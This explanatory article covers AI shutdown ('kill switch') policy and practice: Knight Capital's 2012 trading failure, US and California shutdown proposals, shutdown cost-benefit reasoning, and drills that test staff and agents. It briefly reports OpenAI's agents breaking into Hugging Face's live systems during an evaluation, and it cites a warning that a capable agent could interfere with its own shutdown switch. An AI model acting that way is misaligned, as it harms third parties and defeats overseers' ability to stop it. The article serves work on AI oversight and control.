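An accident at the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows what can go wrong even when the source of the problem is inside one company. Knight was introducing new software on eight servers that passed customers' orders to the stock market. A technician had missed one server, which still held old code that the new orders triggered. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million.

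Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The first remedy then made things worse. Staff rightly suspected the new software, but they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so they began to make the same error as the eighth. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, so staff searched for the cause while the system went on trading.

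Disconnecting all eight servers would have required much less diagnosis, but it would also have stopped customers' legitimate orders. People responding to an AI incident face the same choice between a narrow measure, which does less damage if they have found the right target, and a broad one, which is more likely to work when they are unsure.

### What the bills and proposals require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be technically able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with two other senior officials, could order any of these steps. The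 company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would check by audit, inspection or similar means. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

The bill does not require a company to demonstrate its switch before an emergency or to hold exercises with the staff who would use it. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, which could include both.

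The bill's definition of an incident may also exclude the Hugging Face attack, which Congressman Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites as one of two reasons for the legislation. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an evaluation, so OpenAI could claim the exemption. The department could reply that breaking into another company's live systems was not part of a structured test, but it would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency.

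Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still a proposal when CSET published its explainer in mid-November. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to quickly pass a related bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to maintain a full shutdown capability. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order did not itself require companies to install a switch. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026),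 one idea was a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify.

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and that the state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its guidance.

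| Proposal | Technical capability | Demonstration beforehand | Staff exercises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Required | Not required | Not required | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
| California's September order | Asked experts how to require one | Asked for continuing independent checks | None announced | In force, but places no shutdown duty on developers |
| California's November recommendations | Required | Required | None announced | Not binding without new legislation |

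California's legislators can propose new bills from 7 December 2026. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them on shutdown authority.

The November recommendations are stronger than the federal bill because they call for evidence before an emergency. But a company might satisfy them with a prepared demonstration in which an engineer shuts down a model at a time agreed with the auditor. This would test only the step in the 30-second row of the invented timeline. To test the other steps, legislators would have to require exercises with the people who would notice the harm and decide what to do.

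### The cost of stopping the wrong thing

The UK government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's kill-switch amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a software company's executive, the government reasoned that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch, especially in a country that depends on foreign models, but a weaker one against requiring each developer to be able to stop its own systems. California also has more leverage than Britain because many of the largest developers are based there.

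A developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls. Once it has published the model for anyone to download, other people can keep running it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* also warns that a capable agent might interfere with the switch, and that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that rely on the model.

A simple rule helps to compare the harm with the disruption. Let p be the chance that the suspected system is really causing the harm, H the further harm that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile on average if

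p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system could do another $200 million of damage. Closing the whole service costs $10 million, so it makes sense if staff think the chance of that damage is above 5%. Suspending one account costs $500,000, so it makes sense above 0.25% if it would stop all of the harm, or above 0.5% if it would stop only half. Staff can therefore justify a narrow measure on very weak evidence, and use a broader one if the harm continues.

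The harm that a shutdown can still prevent (H) also shrinks while people deliberate. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July, too late for a shutdown to prevent the damage they had done at Hugging Face the week before. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting its servers early would probably have been worth the lost business, even if the staff were very unsure of the cause.

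In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's model Fable 5 out of service because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware reports that the model was offline for 18 days and that Anthropic restored it with a single filter, which blocked one technique for finding software vulnerabilities. This narrower measure was enough, although Anthropic may have needed part of those 18 days to develop it.

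### Stand-down drills and crisis games

Several writers have proposed testing shutdowns before agents get access to important systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls such a test a "stand-down drill". An organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. Testers should include groups of agents working together, since a test of one agent can miss what a group could do.

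In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for internet providers. An employee asks a test agent to carry out several harmless actions, including sending a message to a supplier and updating an account. The employee withdraws permission halfway through, while the message and the update are still pending. Someone else then checks whether the pending actions stopped, the agent's credentials became invalid and the tasks it had passed to other agents ended.

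These are good tests of the equipment, and they cover the last step of the chain. But they are prepared demonstrations, because the employee knows beforehand which agent to stop and when.

Crisis games focus on decisions. In *Infinite Potential*, the US research organisation RAND describes a game it ran four times with different participants, who had to advise the US president during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, which is some evidence that people need to trace an attack before choosing a response. But in the second round, set about a week later, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, so the game couldn't show how long people would take to find this out. *Responding to the Unknown*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a similar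 simulation, after which one participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

In at least one published exercise, held in June 2024, US officials and AI companies practised responding to a cyberattack involving a critical AI system (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). This is useful practice in working together, but weaker preparation for an attack by a company's own AI agents, because the staff may not suspect them.

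### A drill that tests the staff

A drill of the whole shutdown process should start from the conditions in which staff are most likely to fail.

1. The organisers tell staff that a drill will take place in the next six months, but not when. They build a separate copy of the company's systems, so that no command given in the drill can affect customers.
2. The drill begins at 3 a.m. on a Saturday with the normal night shift. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday, and this is a direct way to find out.
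3. Test agents carry out harmless actions that look like data theft. The first sign is an email from another company, which has agreed to play the victim, to the developer's ordinary security address.
4. The records fit three explanations: an intruder with a stolen password, a misbehaving agent and an authorised security test. A colleague confirms, truthfully, that such a test is on the schedule for that night.
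5. The manager who usually approves shutdowns does not answer the phone, because the organisers have asked her not to. The staff have to find a deputy or decide whether they may act themselves.
6. After the staff use the switch, their main display shows that everything has stopped, but one task that the agent had passed on is still running. Only a separate network record shows it.

Observers should start timing at the first harmful action, not at the email or the first alert. They should record when each of the six steps ends, and ask the staff afterwards what they believed at each point. A company that learns only that the shutdown took 95 minutes won't know what to fix. If it also learns that staff spent 40 of those minutes finding someone with authority, it could let the night shift suspend accounts without asking.

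Organisers should set the pass criteria before a drill. To pass, staff might have to contain the activity within 60 minutes, leave unrelated systems running and find the remaining task. A few drills can reveal causes of delay but are far too few to establish a failure rate.

In some drills, the suspicious activity should turn out to be the authorised test. Otherwise, staff could learn to pass the drills by shutting everything down at the first sign of trouble, and the company would not discover how often staff stop a system that is working properly.
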